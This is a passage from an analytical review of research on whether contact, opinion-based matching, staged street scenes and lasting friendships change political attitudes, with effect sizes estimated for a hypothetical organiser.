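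Lowe found a milder version of the problem in his own 2021 study, which assigned 1,261 young men in India to cricket teams drawn from one caste or several. Players whose teammates all came from other castes later picked about 50% more other-caste players for a future match. The effect spread somewhat to trade and friendship with other-caste men outside their team, but it was weaker there and stayed within the village's social network. Lowe also randomised the opponents, and playing against men of other castes seemed to make relations worse. That estimate is imprecise, but it supports Allport's condition about common goals.

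In the few experiments that measured both, effects on attitudes or behaviour towards the whole group were 0.14 to 0.20 SD smaller than effects on outcomes that included the people met. That gap is larger than the average effect of contact, 0.08 SD. Subtracting the gap from that average would be a mistake, though, because 85% of the results behind the average already concern the whole group.

People may fail to generalise because one friendly teammate is weak evidence about millions of strangers. They may also protect a stereotype by treating the teammate as an exception, which psychologists call subtyping. In another experiment from India, which bears on both explanations, Hindus worked for six days either with the same Muslim partner or with a different one each day (Chakraborty, Ghosh, Lowe and Nellis, 2024). Working with the same partner created stronger social and economic ties, but only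 working with different partners changed beliefs about Muslims in general. Neither arrangement changed behaviour towards Muslims in general.

Some psychologists argue that people generalise more from one person to the group when that person's membership is obvious and they seem typical of the group. Others argue that contact works best when group labels are less noticeable. If the first view is right, an organiser may need to draw attention to the group, which could reveal the purpose of the meeting. Researchers often play down group labels to stop participants from guessing the hypothesis, and this may have weakened some of their results.

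It would also help explain why a ten-minute conversation on a doorstep can achieve as much as weeks in a shared room. Canvassers name the group and ask the voter to think about it. Lowe reanalysed Broockman and Kalla's published data to separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of the canvasser's identity. Meeting a transgender canvasser had an effect of about 0.1 SD at the first follow-up in Miami and no detectable effect afterwards. In the later immigration experiment, meeting an immigrant canvasser had a slightly negative effect (−0.05 SD). So the conversation accounts for most of deep canvassing's effect, and an organiser who arranges a meeting without guiding what people discuss leaves out the more effective part.

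### Why online contact shows larger effects

In Lowe's data, online experiments had effects about 0.25 SD larger than in-person ones. This is surprising because six of the seven online experiments used only text messages, and none lasted more than about an hour.

Lowe offers three explanations. People may feel less anxious when they type to a stranger than when they sit opposite one. Participants may pay more attention in online studies, both during the contact and in the survey afterwards. Or they may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which is easier when the chat and the questionnaire are obviously parts of the same study. If the last explanation is correct, some of the extra effect isn't real.

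The online and in-person experiments also differed in the groups they paired. Six of the seven online experiments paired supporters of rival parties, and no in-person experiment in the collection did. Party supporters may be easier to warm to each other than ethnic or religious groups are. The seventh experiment is evidence against this, because it found strong effects from WhatsApp conversations between religious groups in India, but it is only one study. Until someone randomises the same pairs to meet online or in person, nobody can say how much the medium contributes. Orchestrated encounters take place in person, so their estimate should not include the extra effect found online. The average of 0.08 SD includes some online experiments, so it may be slightly too high for in-person meetings.

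### The case for contact

There is still a good case for the contact hypothesis. Clochard found that publication bias could not account for the whole effect. One correction for this bias lowered the 2026 average from 0.29 to 0.24 SD. A stricter method, which reconstructs the average using only the results that were not significantly positive, still gave 0.17 SD, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.43. Of 209 outcomes, only eight were significantly negative. The effects also did not appear to fade with time, though researchers may be more likely to run a follow-up when the first results are good.

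The experiments counted as well designed may not have been especially close to Allport's ideal. Lowe recorded only whether each condition was present. Clochard asked online participants to judge how fully each experiment met a similar list of conditions, and the average scores ran from 60 to 69 out of 100. No experiment fully met any condition. Contact that met the conditions more fully might therefore have larger effects, but Clochard found that experiments with stronger common goals had smaller effects, the opposite of what one would expect from Allport and the cricket study.

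Most experiments could also miss changes that spread through a community. If participants influence friends in the control group, the difference between the groups shrinks and the effect looks too small. Grady and colleagues (2023) avoided this in Nigeria by randomising whole communities of farmers and herders. Ten communities received an 18-month programme of joint committees, public forums and mediation, and five did not. Attitudes improved in those ten, though most residents had not taken part directly. This is weak support for a spillover multiplier above 1, because the study covered only 15 communities and the programme included much besides contact. The study in Lebanon found little spillover at home, since the teenagers' parents mostly did not change their views.

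Few other ways of reducing prejudice have been tested as strictly as Lowe tested contact. He still recommends contact where it is cheap to include, and he doubts that any alternative would clearly do better. Schools have to seat their pupils anyway, so even an effect of 0.05 SD from mixing groups could be worth having.

### From warmer feelings to policy views

These experiments measure prejudice and relations between groups, which is only one of the four kinds of outcome an analyst might care about. Of Clochard's 209 outcomes, 152 are survey answers, 21 come from games with money or tokens, and 11 are tests of unconscious associations. The other 25 are actions in the field, such as trading with members of the other group, marrying one or choosing one as a roommate. Some survey questions concern policy, including one about abolishing affirmative action in college admissions, but the averages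 combine them with questions about warmth and trust.

Studies that measure policy opinions separately are discouraging for an organiser. The Norwegian soldiers changed their minds about immigrants' work ethic but not about their welfare rights. Among members of disadvantaged groups, contact may even go with less support for policies that would benefit them. *Meta-Analysis of the “Ironic” Effects of Intergroup Contact* covers 98 studies with 213,085 people from such groups and finds a correlation of −0.07 between contact and support for reparative policies. The correlation is small, varies between studies and may have causes other than contact. Still, it suggests that friendlier relations can make an unequal situation seem less unfair.

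E is about 0.08 SD for feelings about a group after contact alone, and up to 0.15 SD after a whole programme. It should be lower for views on a policy that affects the group. If half of the change in feeling carried over, contact alone would shift policy views by 0.04 SD, or at most 2 percentage points. The one-half figure is a guess, and a generous one given the Norwegian results. Contact should not change views on a policy that concerns no particular group, such as a water tariff. None of the meta-analyses estimates the effect on votes, and the weak effects of canvassing on party choice give no reason to assume it is above zero.

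## The effect of choosing who talks to whom

Contact experiments mostly bring people together across lines of religion, caste or nationality. An organiser could instead choose who meets whom based on their political opinions. This is the approach closest to what algorithms already do, since software commonly pairs strangers using a questionnaire. The best evidence on its effects comes from a German newspaper project. Meetings between people who disagreed made them less hostile to the other side but did not bring their views closer together, while meetings between people who agreed made their views more extreme.

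### How Germany Talks paired strangers

The weekly newspaper *Die Zeit* started Germany Talks in 2017 to get people from opposing political camps to meet. In the 2018 round, 19,141 people filled in a registration form with seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether Germany should have stricter border controls and whether city centres should be free of cars. Software then matched each person with someone within 20 kilometres who had answered as many questions differently as possible. The matching ran only once, and nobody could ask for a different partner.

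In *How In-Person Conversations Shape Political Polarization*, Fang, Heuser and Stötzer (2023) report that 54% of the people matched got a like-minded partner, although the software was meant to pair people who disagreed. They called a pair like-minded if the two had disagreed on fewer than four of the seven questions, and contrary-minded otherwise. They estimate that 83% of participants belonged to a broadly left-wing camp, and many of them could therefore only be paired with someone from their own side.

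Each participant then received an email with their partner's first name, age, gender and short self-description, and a list of the questions on which the two disagreed. The organisers put two people in touch only if both accepted. About 4,200 pairs met, most of them on 23 September 2018, so roughly 44% of those who registered had a conversation.

### Why the study compares people who accepted first

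People who go to meet a stranger probably differ from people who back out, so Fang and colleagues looked only at participants who had accepted their match before the partner replied. All of them were willing to meet, and whether they got the chance depended on their partner. Of the 775 with a like-minded partner, 514 received a yes and 261 did not; of the 748 with a contrary-minded partner, 455 did and 293 did not.

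The partner's reply was not random, because something in the email could have put the partner off. Women got a yes more often than men, and people who thought Donald Trump was good for the United States got one less often. But age, gender, political answers and other traits together barely predicted who got a yes, so most partners probably decided for unrelated reasons, such as other plans for that Sunday. The researchers adjusted for these traits, though they never saw the names or self-descriptions. The design is weaker than a randomised experiment, but it deals with the most obvious source of bias.

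About 13% of the pairs who accepted each other never met. The researchers counted them as treated anyway, so the effect of an actual meeting is about 15% larger than the intention-to-treat figures below.

### More extreme with allies, less hostile after meeting opponents

The meetings lasted 140 minutes on average, mostly in cafés, parks and homes, with no moderator. About a week later, participants rated their agreement with eleven political statements. Fang and colleagues calculated how far each person's answers were from the midpoint of the scale and from the average participant's answers. Talking to a like-minded partner increased these distances by 0.16 and 0.13 SD. For people with contrary-minded partners, the changes were 0.00 and −0.03 SD, neither distinguishable from zero.

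Contrary-minded pairs talked for longer than like-minded pairs (a median of 150 minutes against 120), and pairs were more likely to discuss a topic if they disagreed about it. One possible reason opinions did not move is that people learn less from those they disagree with. In an experiment reported in *Talking across the Aisle* (Tripodi, 2025), American Democrats and Republicans discussed policy-relevant facts by video and found it harder to learn from the other side.

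Among the German participants who met, 60% believed that their views and their partner's had come somewhat closer, although the average change was zero. An organiser who measured success by asking people how the conversation went would therefore overestimate it. People who found a discussion with an opponent productive tended to become more moderate, and people who did not tended to become more extreme. This correlation may not be causal, because people whose views were already softening may have been more willing to call the discussion productive.

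Feelings changed much more. Meeting a partner with opposing views reduced negative stereotypes by about 0.27 SD and a broader index of affective polarization by 0.28 SD. Participants answered survey questions about an imagined person with opposing views, such as whether that person was poorly informed, so they had generalised from one partner to the other side, which the footballers in Iraq apparently had not done. The effect roughly doubled when participants rated the personal side of the meeting one SD better than average, and disappeared when they rated it one SD worse.

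The size of the effect, 0.28 SD, is less certain than its direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.43, and *The Effects of Face-To-Face Conversations on Polarization* (Heuser and Stötzer, 2022), an earlier analysis of the same meetings, estimated a reduction of 0.35 SD. The participants were also unusual. They had volunteered to discuss politics with a stranger, 67% had a university degree, and only 7% favoured the far-right AfD.

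*Does Contact Reduce Affective Polarization?* (Blattner and Koenen, 2023) studied the later 2021 round, which the pandemic had moved to video calls. According to Fang and colleagues, talking to an opponent again reduced affective polarization but not ideological polarization, and people also behaved differently in games with real money. The benefits were concentrated among participants who had been less interested in the conversation, so a sample of volunteers may understate the effect on everyone else.

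Blattner and Rasocha (2025), in *Breaking the Bubble*, tested that possibility in Brazil. They recruited people through advertisements that did not mention politics, then paid them about twice the daily minimum wage to discuss politics by video for at least 30 minutes with someone from the other side. Before the calls, 63% of participants predicted that such a conversation would end in a hostile confrontation, but hostility towards the other side fell by about 0.4 SD. The drop was more than twice as large among people who started out more hostile than the median as among the rest. A three-minute video of other people's experiences, with corrections of common misconceptions, had a similar effect in the short run, so an organiser who only wanted to improve feelings might not need to arrange meetings.

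### Whether it helps to talk about politics

American experiments seem to disagree about whether political conversation makes people warmer towards voters of the other party. Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired Democrats with Republicans for video calls. Talking about their perfect day made people much warmer towards the other party's voters, but talking about what they liked in their own party or disliked in the other had no significant effect. Yet Rossiter and Carlson (2022), in *Partisan Group Threat and the Consequences of Cross-partisan Conversation*, found that an eight-minute text chat about the 2020 election, held just after Joe Biden's inauguration, made people warmer.

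| Study | Conversation | Comparison group | Improvement in feelings | Last follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | In person, over 2 hours, free choice of topic | No meeting | 0.28 SD after a week | — |
| Blattner and Rasocha | Video, 30 minutes or more, politics | Watched a video on cooking or travel | 0.4 SD | Still present at 3 months |
| Santoro and Broockman | Video, about 12 to 14 minutes, perfect day | Same conversation, partner's party not mentioned | 0.34 and 0.41 SD in two experiments | Gone at 3 months (first experiment) |
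| Santoro and Broockman | Video, about 14 to 18 minutes, the parties | Perfect-day conversation, partner's party not mentioned | Not significant | — |
| Rossiter and Carlson | Text, 8 minutes, the 2020 election | Wrote an essay alone | 6.2 points out of 100 | 4.5 points after 3 days |

Much of the disagreement comes from the comparison groups. Rossiter and Carlson compared a conversation with no conversation. In Santoro and Broockman's experiments, everybody talked to a supporter of the other party, but people in the comparison group were not told which party their partner supported. Their 0.34 SD is therefore the effect of learning that a pleasant stranger supports the other party. Their result for political topics means that a conversation about the parties raised warmth no more than a friendly chat with someone whose party went unmentioned, though it could still have raised warmth more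 than having no conversation.

The null result is also imprecise, because the second experiment divided only 338 people among four groups. For conversations about the other party's flaws, the estimated gain in warmth was 0.15 SD, and the reported significance level implies an interval from roughly −0.08 to 0.38. An effect as large as the German one is well within that interval. The length of the conversation may matter too. Fang and colleagues suggest that a long meeting gives people time for personal subjects as well as political ones, whereas people with 15 minutes and instructions to discuss their parties may discuss nothing else.

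The American effects are closer in size than they look in standard deviations. Rossiter and Carlson report a 6.2-point effect as 0.55 SD, while the first perfect-day experiment's 9-point effect on the same kind of thermometer was 0.34 SD. The figures differ in this way probably because Rossiter and Carlson analysed the change in each person's rating, and changes vary less than the ratings themselves.

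Talking about politics with an opponent probably reduces hostility compared with not talking at all, though in a short call a friendly topic works better. This is a problem for an organiser who wants to promote a policy, because the topic that most reliably creates goodwill is unrelated to the policy. The conversations about a perfect day did not make people more favourable to the other party's policies.

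### Pairing people with an ally who disagrees

Party and opinion usually go together, so a person who talks to a political opponent generally encounters both a party they dislike and a view they disagree with. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* by using an AI chatbot as the conversation partner. In short conversations with 1,983 American adults, the chatbot presented itself as a supporter of either party and took either side of an issue the participant had chosen.

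Participants' own positions did not shift in any condition of the experiment, even when they talked to a dissenting ally, whose argument they had no partisan reason to dismiss. Compared with talking to an ally who agreed, talking to an ally who disagreed narrowed the gap in warmth between the parties by 3.1 points, mainly because people cooled towards their own side. Talking to an opponent who agreed narrowed it by 5.3 points. After at least a month, the only remaining effect was that people who had talked to a dissenting ally still saw their own party as further from them on the issue. A human ally might be more persuasive than a chatbot playing one, especially over a longer conversation.

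### Matching by race, gender and age

Campaigns have long tried to send canvassers who resemble the voters they visit. In *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues reanalysed eight experiments, with 6,139 observations, to test whether this helps. Six were the deep-canvassing experiments behind the average effect of about 0.10 SD, and the other two were the experiments with video calls between Democrats and Republicans. People were paired at random, or nearly so, which let the researchers compare how much effect conversations had when the two people shared a characteristic and when they did not.

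In the canvassing experiments, the effect was 0.007 SD larger when the canvasser and voter shared a race, with a standard error of 0.028. The true gain could be as high as 0.06 SD, still well below the 0.10 SD that the researchers calculated would justify the cost of matching. Results for gender were similar, and the video calls also showed no clear benefit from matching. Yet when Broockman and colleagues surveyed a small convenience sample of campaign practitioners and academics, 80% had expected canvassers to be more persuasive with voters of their own race. The researchers' explanation is that people rely on who is speaking when they are hardly paying attention, but a real conversation makes them think about what the other person says.

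These eight experiments did not match people by ideology or political interest, and few of the conversations were about a subject connected to the shared characteristic, such as a race-related policy when both people were of the same race. All took place in the United States, and none was part of a candidate's campaign. Only 5% of cases matched on race, gender and age at once, too few to rule out a useful gain from matching on all three.

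Matching people on tastes and interests may be more promising. Fang and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Balietti and colleagues in which reading an essay by someone with opposing views brought opinions closer together, particularly when reader and writer had a lot in common outside politics. Reading an essay is very different from meeting someone, but software can easily match people by hobbies. An algorithm could also look for the individual talker who would best suit a given target, though none of these studies tried this. That is harder than finding two people of the same age, and closer to personalising an AI message for its reader.

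### What an organiser could gain from matching

On this evidence, matching strengthens people's existing views more readily than it converts opponents. Two supporters of a housing scheme who are seated together may both become more convinced. If an opponent is seated beside a supporter, the two sides will probably like each other better, but the opponent will probably still be against the scheme. Undecided guests are a better target, but Germany Talks provides little evidence about them because it made everyone answer yes or no.

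The evidence that agreement hardens views is weaker than the evidence for warmer feelings, because it comes from a single round of Germany Talks. The chatbot experiment by Kim and colleagues is slight evidence against it. If agreement hardened views, people who talked to an ally who agreed with them should have ended up more extreme than the other participants, and they did not. But the conversation had at most four exchanges, so it is weak evidence about the effect of talking for two hours in a café.

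The German figure of about 0.15 SD is in standard deviations of extremeness, meaning how far people's answers are from the midpoint, so it must be converted to standard deviations of opinion before it can be used as E. If answers to one question follow a bell curve centred on the midpoint, their distances from the midpoint vary only 0.6 times as much as the answers do, and an outward shift of 0.15 SD in extremeness equals about 0.09 SD in opinion. The average shift on each topic was probably smaller, since the German measure combined eleven topics.

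Even a shift of 0.09 SD would win no new supporters, because it moves people further in the direction they already lean. If every supporter of a policy in an evenly split population had such a meeting, average opinion would shift by about 0.045 SD. Any gain would be in what supporters do afterward, such as voting, donating or signing petitions. This is plausible, because AI conversations raised petition-signing mainly among people who already backed the cause, but none of the matching studies measured such actions.

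For converting opponents, the central estimate of E from matching alone is zero. The interval around the German result is consistent with opponents becoming less extreme by up to 0.09 SD, or about 0.05 SD in opinion on the same bell-curve assumption. Near an even split, that would be a shift of 2 to 2.5 percentage points, which is a reasonable high value. The most encouraging result for an organiser comes from Santoro and Broockman's second experiment, in which people who discussed the other party's flaws with one of its supporters moved 0.17 SD towards that party's policies. The result was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested, and nobody had told the participants to persuade each other.

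## The effect of staged scenes

An organiser who matches people still depends on what they say to each other, but one who stages a scene only needs the target to notice it. Field experiments have found that scenes as simple as two strangers on a railway platform can change survey answers or the number of people who sign a petition. Some of these effects look larger than those of a doorstep conversation. But researchers took most of the measurements within moments of the scene, and they could not always predict the direction of the change.

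### Spanish speakers on the platform

In 2012 the political scientist Ryan Enos hired pairs of native Spanish speakers to wait for trains in the suburbs of Boston. He published the experiment as *Causal Effect of Intergroup Contact on Exclusionary Attitudes* (2014). Seth Ariel Green's *Attitudes Towards Immigrants Among Boston-area Commuters* describes the design. Enos chose nine stations in mostly white suburbs, where on average 4.4% of residents were Hispanic. At each station he took two rush-hour trains that ran close together and picked one at random. A pair then waited for that train on ten working days, with no instructions about whether to talk to other passengers.

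Commuters answered a survey before the pairs arrived. Half answered it again after three days and half after ten. The survey asked whether the United States should admit more or fewer immigrants from Mexico, whether people who had immigrated illegally should be able to stay if they had a job and no criminal record, and whether the state should make English its official language.

Commuters who had shared a platform with the Spanish speakers answered all three questions less favourably to immigrants than the comparison group did. The differences were statistically significant for the first two questions. The third difference was smaller, and most people already wanted English to be the official language. Commuters did not become more conservative in general. According to The Journalist's Resource's *Testing exclusionary attitudes toward immigrants*, the effect was stronger among people who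 waited on the platform instead of in their cars, as one would expect if the Spanish speakers were the cause.

The effect was weaker after ten days than after three. Enos thinks people were getting used to the newcomers. Chance may also explain part of the difference, since each follow-up covered only half the respondents. The ten-day group had seen the newcomers for longer, so the difference doesn't show how fast the effect of a scene fades once it is over. Everyone waiting for a given train had the same treatment, so the experiment compared only nine pairs of trains, however many commuters answered.

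### Signatures near a poor man and a parked BMW

In *Exposure to inequality affects support for redistribution* (2017), Melissa Sands staged signs of poverty in rich shopping districts around Boston. A white or black actor stood within 20 feet of a petitioner. Sometimes he wore shabby clothes and carried himself like a poor man, and sometimes the same man was well dressed and seemed to be waiting for a friend. He never begged or started a conversation.

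The petitioner approached every third adult who walked past the actor. Half the time the petition was for a "millionaires' tax" on incomes above $1 million, and half the time it was for reducing the use of plastic bags. The plastic bag petition was a placebo. If a shabby man merely makes people hurry on, both petitions should get fewer signatures.

Petitioners approached 2,591 people over 15 days. Sands's regression results imply these signing rates:

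| Man near the petitioner | Signed for the tax | Signed against plastic bags |
|---|---|---|
| White, affluent | 14.2% | 20.5% |
| White, poor | 6.0% | 23.2% |
| Black, affluent | 9.1% | 16.5% |
| Black, poor | 7.9% | 20.5% |

The share of people who signed in support of the tax fell from 14% to 6% when the white actor looked poor rather than affluent, but hardly changed when the black actor did. Every condition included an actor, so we don't know how many people would have signed with no actor there. The rate beside the affluent white actor stands out from the others, so he may have raised signing, rather than the poor white actor having lowered it.

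Sands and de Kadt (2020), in *Local exposure to inequality raises support of people of low wealth*, reversed the scene by placing wealth among poor people. They parked a BMW near petitioners in seven neighbourhoods of Soweto, South Africa. One petition called for taxing the wealthy and the other, again a placebo, was about nuclear energy. UC Merced's *Political Scientists Study Effects of Affluence in Newest Nature Publication* (2020) reports that, after accounting for the baseline, people were 11 percentage points more likely to sign the tax petition when the car was there.

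"Accounting for the baseline" matters a great deal here. According to Nature Asia, the car made people much less likely to sign the nuclear petition and no less likely to sign the tax petition. The 11 points are the difference between those two changes:

**(tax with car − tax without car) − (placebo with car − placebo without car) = 11 points**

Reynolds (2020), in *Visible reminders of inequality can raise support for taxing the wealthy*, puts the car's general deterrent effect at 9%. If that figure is in percentage points and describes the placebo, signatures for the tax rose by only about 2 points. The researchers assume that the car would have put off as many tax signers as placebo signers if it had not also reminded them of inequality. That is a sensible way to study how inequality affects people, but an organiser who wanted signatures would have gained few or none.

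Both experiments measured signatures given moments after people passed the scene, so neither shows whether anyone felt differently about taxes the next day. Sands told the Harvard Gazette, in *Inequality's influence*, that the Boston effect was probably "something that just occurs in the moment" and might even reverse with repeated exposure. The only hint of a longer-lasting effect comes from a 2015 survey that Sands and de Kadt also analysed. Soweto residents with more signs of wealth within a kilometre of home were more in favour of taxing the rich, while wealth five or ten kilometres away made no difference. But residents weren't randomly assigned to their neighbourhoods, so something else about those places could explain the pattern.

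### How firm the findings are

In *Some experiments are just too noisy to tell us much of anything*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2018) thinks the Boston street experiment shows very little. In the main comparison, which pools white and black actors, support for the tax fell by 4.4 points, but the fall was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from about −9 points to just above zero). Sands had also registered the opposite prediction, that seeing poverty would raise support for the tax. Gelman argues that with so many possible comparisons between actors, petitions and kinds of passer-by, a few will look significant by luck.

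The political scientist Matt Blackwell replied that Sands had analysed a standard design in the standard way, and that a wrong guess about direction should not count against a study when theory gives so little guidance. This is a fair defence of Sands's conduct, but it does not make the estimate more precise. The claim that only the white actor mattered is especially weak, because the effects for the white and black actors differed by 7.0 points with a standard error of 4.7, which is well within the range of chance. If the four tax conditions were equal in size, the fall from 14% to 6% means roughly 47 signatures compared with 20.

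The train experiment also has problems. A reader commenting under Gelman's post noted that Enos had used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach significance in the predicted direction, and had not adjusted for asking three questions. According to the reader, only the question about the number of immigrants would remain significant under a stricter test, and barely so. Enos replied that he agreed with nearly all of the reader's comments.

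Retraction Watch's *Political scientist asks for correction, gets flip-flop* (2018) describes a separate mistake in the paper, where a table and a figure labelled one question as being about the children of undocumented immigrants, though Enos had asked about working adults without a criminal record. The error does not change the results, but it went uncorrected for more than four years, through dozens of talks and a book, and other scholars tried to replicate the experiment without asking about it. Enos said in 2018 that one group was attempting a replication in Germany. Its outcome is worth checking before relying on the original.

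Newer staged scenes are much larger, but they test how people treat the stranger in front of them, and someone who helps an immigrant may still want less immigration. Choi, Poertner and Sambanis (2024), in *The Hijab Penalty*, exposed 3,797 unknowing bystanders in 25 German cities to brief encounters with confederates, to test whether beliefs about Muslims' views on women's rights explain discrimination against Muslim immigrants. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, which Inverse describes, 7,142 German train commuters saw a woman spill a bag of oranges. She appeared sometimes as a white German and sometimes as an immigrant, with or without a hijab.

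### Why the direction is hard to predict

An organiser might well have tried to make immigrants seem familiar and harmless by placing two quiet, ordinary Spanish speakers on a platform, which would have backfired in Boston. Another might have tried to build support for taxing millionaires by putting a poor man where rich people could see him. Sands herself wrongly expected that to work, and Enos admitted that he would have made the same mistake, although her result made sense to him afterwards.

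Schaub et al. (2020) describe conflicting theories about how exposure to refugees affects people's attitudes. Some scholars expect the presence of newcomers to create discord, while contact theory predicts milder attitudes. Others expect personal exposure to have no effect, because people judge immigration by its effect on the country as a whole.

The two inequality experiments could have a common explanation. People may judge how rich they are by comparing themselves with whoever is nearby. A shopper who passes a poor man would then feel rich and worry about paying the tax, while a Soweto resident who passes a BMW would feel poor and want somebody else to pay it. Several people in Boston did refuse to sign, saying that they were millionaires or expected to be. Sands considers two other explanations. Rich people may defend their position by telling themselves that the world is fair, although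 that should have also lowered support when the actor was black. Or white shoppers may blame a poor white man for not trying hard enough. All three explanations came after the results, and each implies something different about which scene would work next time.

Evidence from outside these experiments is also divided. Christensen, Dinesen and Sønderskov, in *Unequal and Unsupportive*, agree with Sands that exposure to poor people weakens support for redistribution among the rich. Yet most research on where people live finds that well-off people with poorer neighbours support redistribution more. The evidence is more consistent for poor people who see wealth. In an experiment by Milena Tsvetkova and colleagues, participants could see the wealth of only some of the others. LSE's *Seeing the rich makes people favour redistribution but also increases political division* reports that when poor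 participants could see many rich ones, votes for taxation rose, but so did dissatisfaction and division. According to Nautilus' *How to Actually Combat Economic Inequality*, the rich did not increase their support in any version of the experiment. A scene staged on a public street, where both rich and poor people would see it, may therefore persuade only some of its audience.

It is easy to change the context in which people make political decisions, which Sands told PsyPost "can be easily manipulated", but it is harder to steer people towards a chosen view.

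### Why scenes seem to beat conversations

Walking past a stranger produced a fall of 8 points, and a canvasser might gain 4 or 5 points from a careful conversation, but much of the gap disappears when both effects are measured in standard deviations (SD). In Sands's main comparison, about 11% of people signed the tax petition when the actor looked affluent. The SD of a yes-or-no outcome at that level is about 0.32, so the 4.4-point fall equals 0.14 SD. The 8-point fall, beside the white actor, is about 0.23 SD. Deep canvassing averaged 0.10 SD, and contact alone, which involves real interaction, averaged 0.08.

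Much of the remaining gap is due to timing. The canvassing researchers usually waited days or weeks before asking about opinions, whereas Sands's petitioners asked right away, within 20 feet of the actor.

Signing is also easier to shift than opinion. To sign, a passer-by has to stop, agree and be willing to write down a name and address, and a scene can affect any of those steps. The millionaires' tax was popular in Massachusetts, where its campaign collected more than 157,000 signatures, so many of the people who walked past without signing may have supported it. AI conversations likewise changed petition-signing much more than attitudes.

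Small samples probably exaggerate the effect too, as they did in the early contact experiments. The standard error of the estimate for the white actor was 3.5 points, so it had to be about 7 points or more to be statistically significant.

Some shoppers must have passed the actor without noticing him, and Sands's figures include them, so the effect on people who did notice was probably larger than the average. An analyst who uses these figures as E should therefore base the delivery rate D on whether the target walked past, not on whether they noticed.

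### How far the results work as an upper bound

For a brief scene with an immediate decision, 0.14 SD is a reasonable high value for E, or about 6 or 7 percentage points near an even split. It comes from the comparison that used all the actors, which is the relevant one because an organiser would not know in advance which actor to choose. The 8-point result is the best case, chosen after the fact, and the 11 points from Soweto are not a gain in signatures. The interval around the 8-point result extends to about 15 points, so none of these figures is a strict limit, but selection and noise make a true effect that large unlikely.

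The central estimate should be zero, because an organiser cannot be confident which way a staged scene will shift opinions. The low value should be −0.14 SD, because a scene can backfire by as much as it can succeed.

These values apply to what people do within a minute or so. The effect on later opinion must be smaller because the effect fades, but no experiment here measured how much of it remained after the scene ended. If the effect is only momentary, as Sands suspects, the lasting change is close to zero. Staged scenes partly make up for this by reaching many people. Petitioners approached every third adult, so roughly 7,800 people walked past Sands's actors, far more than a few canvassers could talk to in the same time.

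The bound also covers only silent scenes. If two confederates praise a refugee family at a bus stop, the target hears an argument as well as forming an impression, which might make the direction of the opinion shift easier to predict and the effect larger. The experiments on platforms and pavements did not test spoken scenes, or anything as large as the rallies that Russian operatives organised in the United States.

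### Consent

The shoppers in Boston never agreed to take part in an experiment. Harvard's ethics committee approved the design and waived the usual consent requirement. The case for a waiver is that people saw only what they might see on any city street, and that asking permission first would have ruined the measurement. In about 30 hours of petitioning, nobody voiced any suspicion of the actors or the petitioners.

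Still, people who signed gave their addresses to support a cause, and Sands used those addresses to estimate how rich their neighbourhoods were. In the train experiment, the more likely harm was to people outside the study, because commuters who turn against immigration may treat immigrants worse or vote accordingly. The Spanish speakers did not know what the experiment was for either until Enos debriefed them, after two weeks in which their presence caused the hostility he was measuring.

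## The effect of lasting relationships and groups

Barnes's argument about friends and partners implies that an organiser who could supply lasting friends would change far more minds than one who could only stage brief encounters with strangers. Studies of people brought together at random, or nearly so, give this claim limited support. A new friend can probably shift a person's views more than one visit from a canvasser, but at most two or three times as much, and mainly when the two friends already think alike. Groups seem to affect what people do more than what they believe.

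### Why friends agree even without influence

Jacques Chirac was a communist sympathiser when he entered Sciences Po, a French university specialising in politics, in 1951. There he befriended a classmate from an aristocratic family, Bernadette Chodron de Courcel. They married in 1956, and he went on to lead the French right. She may have changed his politics, or he may already have been drifting rightwards, which could be part of why they got on.

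The same problem affects any comparison of friends' opinions. People tend to befriend people like themselves, which sociologists call homophily. Friends also live in the same places and hear the same news, and friends who argue about politics may stop seeing each other. Any of these would make friends' views similar even if they never persuaded each other.

In *Friendship Networks and Political Opinions*, Algan, Dalvit and colleagues (2025) asked a later generation of first-year Sciences Po students to place themselves on a ten-point scale from extreme left to extreme right, and to recall where they had stood before arriving. Among pairs who became friends, 67% had been within two points of each other before they met, and 75% were by March. The rise of eight percentage points overstates friends' influence on each other, because the whole year group had moved closer together.

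To separate influence from choice, researchers need companions whom people did not choose, and universities provide them when they allocate rooms.

### Seven months with a roommate

Logan Strother and colleagues surveyed first-year students at two American universities in August 2009, before term began, and again the following spring. The universities had assigned the rooms, considering preferences such as smoking and location but not politics. *College students' political views shift closer to their roommates' views over time* (Ellwood, 2021) reports that the analysis covered 1,641 students, who chose one of five labels from "far left" to "far right". Only 24% chose a different label the second time.

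*College roommates influence each other's political ideology*, Strother's (2021) summary of his own research, reports that students with a more conservative roommate became a little more conservative, and those with a more liberal one a little more liberal. Times Higher Education's *Share a room and, in time, politics too* reports that among students whose roommate had different politics, more than three-quarters kept the same political label. Of those who changed it, more than three-quarters moved towards their roommate.

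These proportions suggest an average shift towards the roommate of roughly 0.15 standard deviations (SD). If a quarter of students moved one label, three-quarters of them towards the roommate and the rest away, the average movement was 0.25 × (0.75 − 0.25), or about an eighth of a label. The answers had an SD of roughly 0.8 labels, judging by the shares on the left and right. The true effect is probably smaller, because some students who called themselves far left in August would have picked a milder label in March whoever they lived with, and for most of them that would have counted as moving towards the roommate.

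An earlier study, David Nickerson's 2005 doctoral dissertation, found even less influence. Nickerson followed randomly assigned roommates at a private college and asked them about many subjects. Roommates significantly affected answers to only two political questions, which concerned President George W. Bush and gay people. The best predictor of a student's opinions at the end of the year was their opinions at the start. This fits the results from the Norwegian army, where sharing a room changed few views on policy.

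### From a shared week to a friendship

Roommates may not like each other, so these studies may understate a friend's influence. *Friendship networks and political opinions* (Algan, Dalvit and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on friendship. In the last week of August 2013, Sciences Po divided about 800 new students into groups of about 16 by alphabetical order of surname. The groups played games and toured Paris, with no political activities, and then dissolved. The researchers surveyed the students the following March.

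According to the 2025 draft, being in the same group brought two students' opinions 0.16 points closer on the ten-point scale. The average gap between two students was 1.93 points. Individual opinions had an SD of 1.71 points, so if both students moved equally, each moved by about 0.05 SD.

Being in the same group also raised the chance that two students were friends six months later by about 17 percentage points. If the groups affected opinions only through these friendships, dividing the first effect by the second, with less rounding, gives the effect of a friendship:

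**0.158 ÷ 0.165 ≈ 0.96 points**

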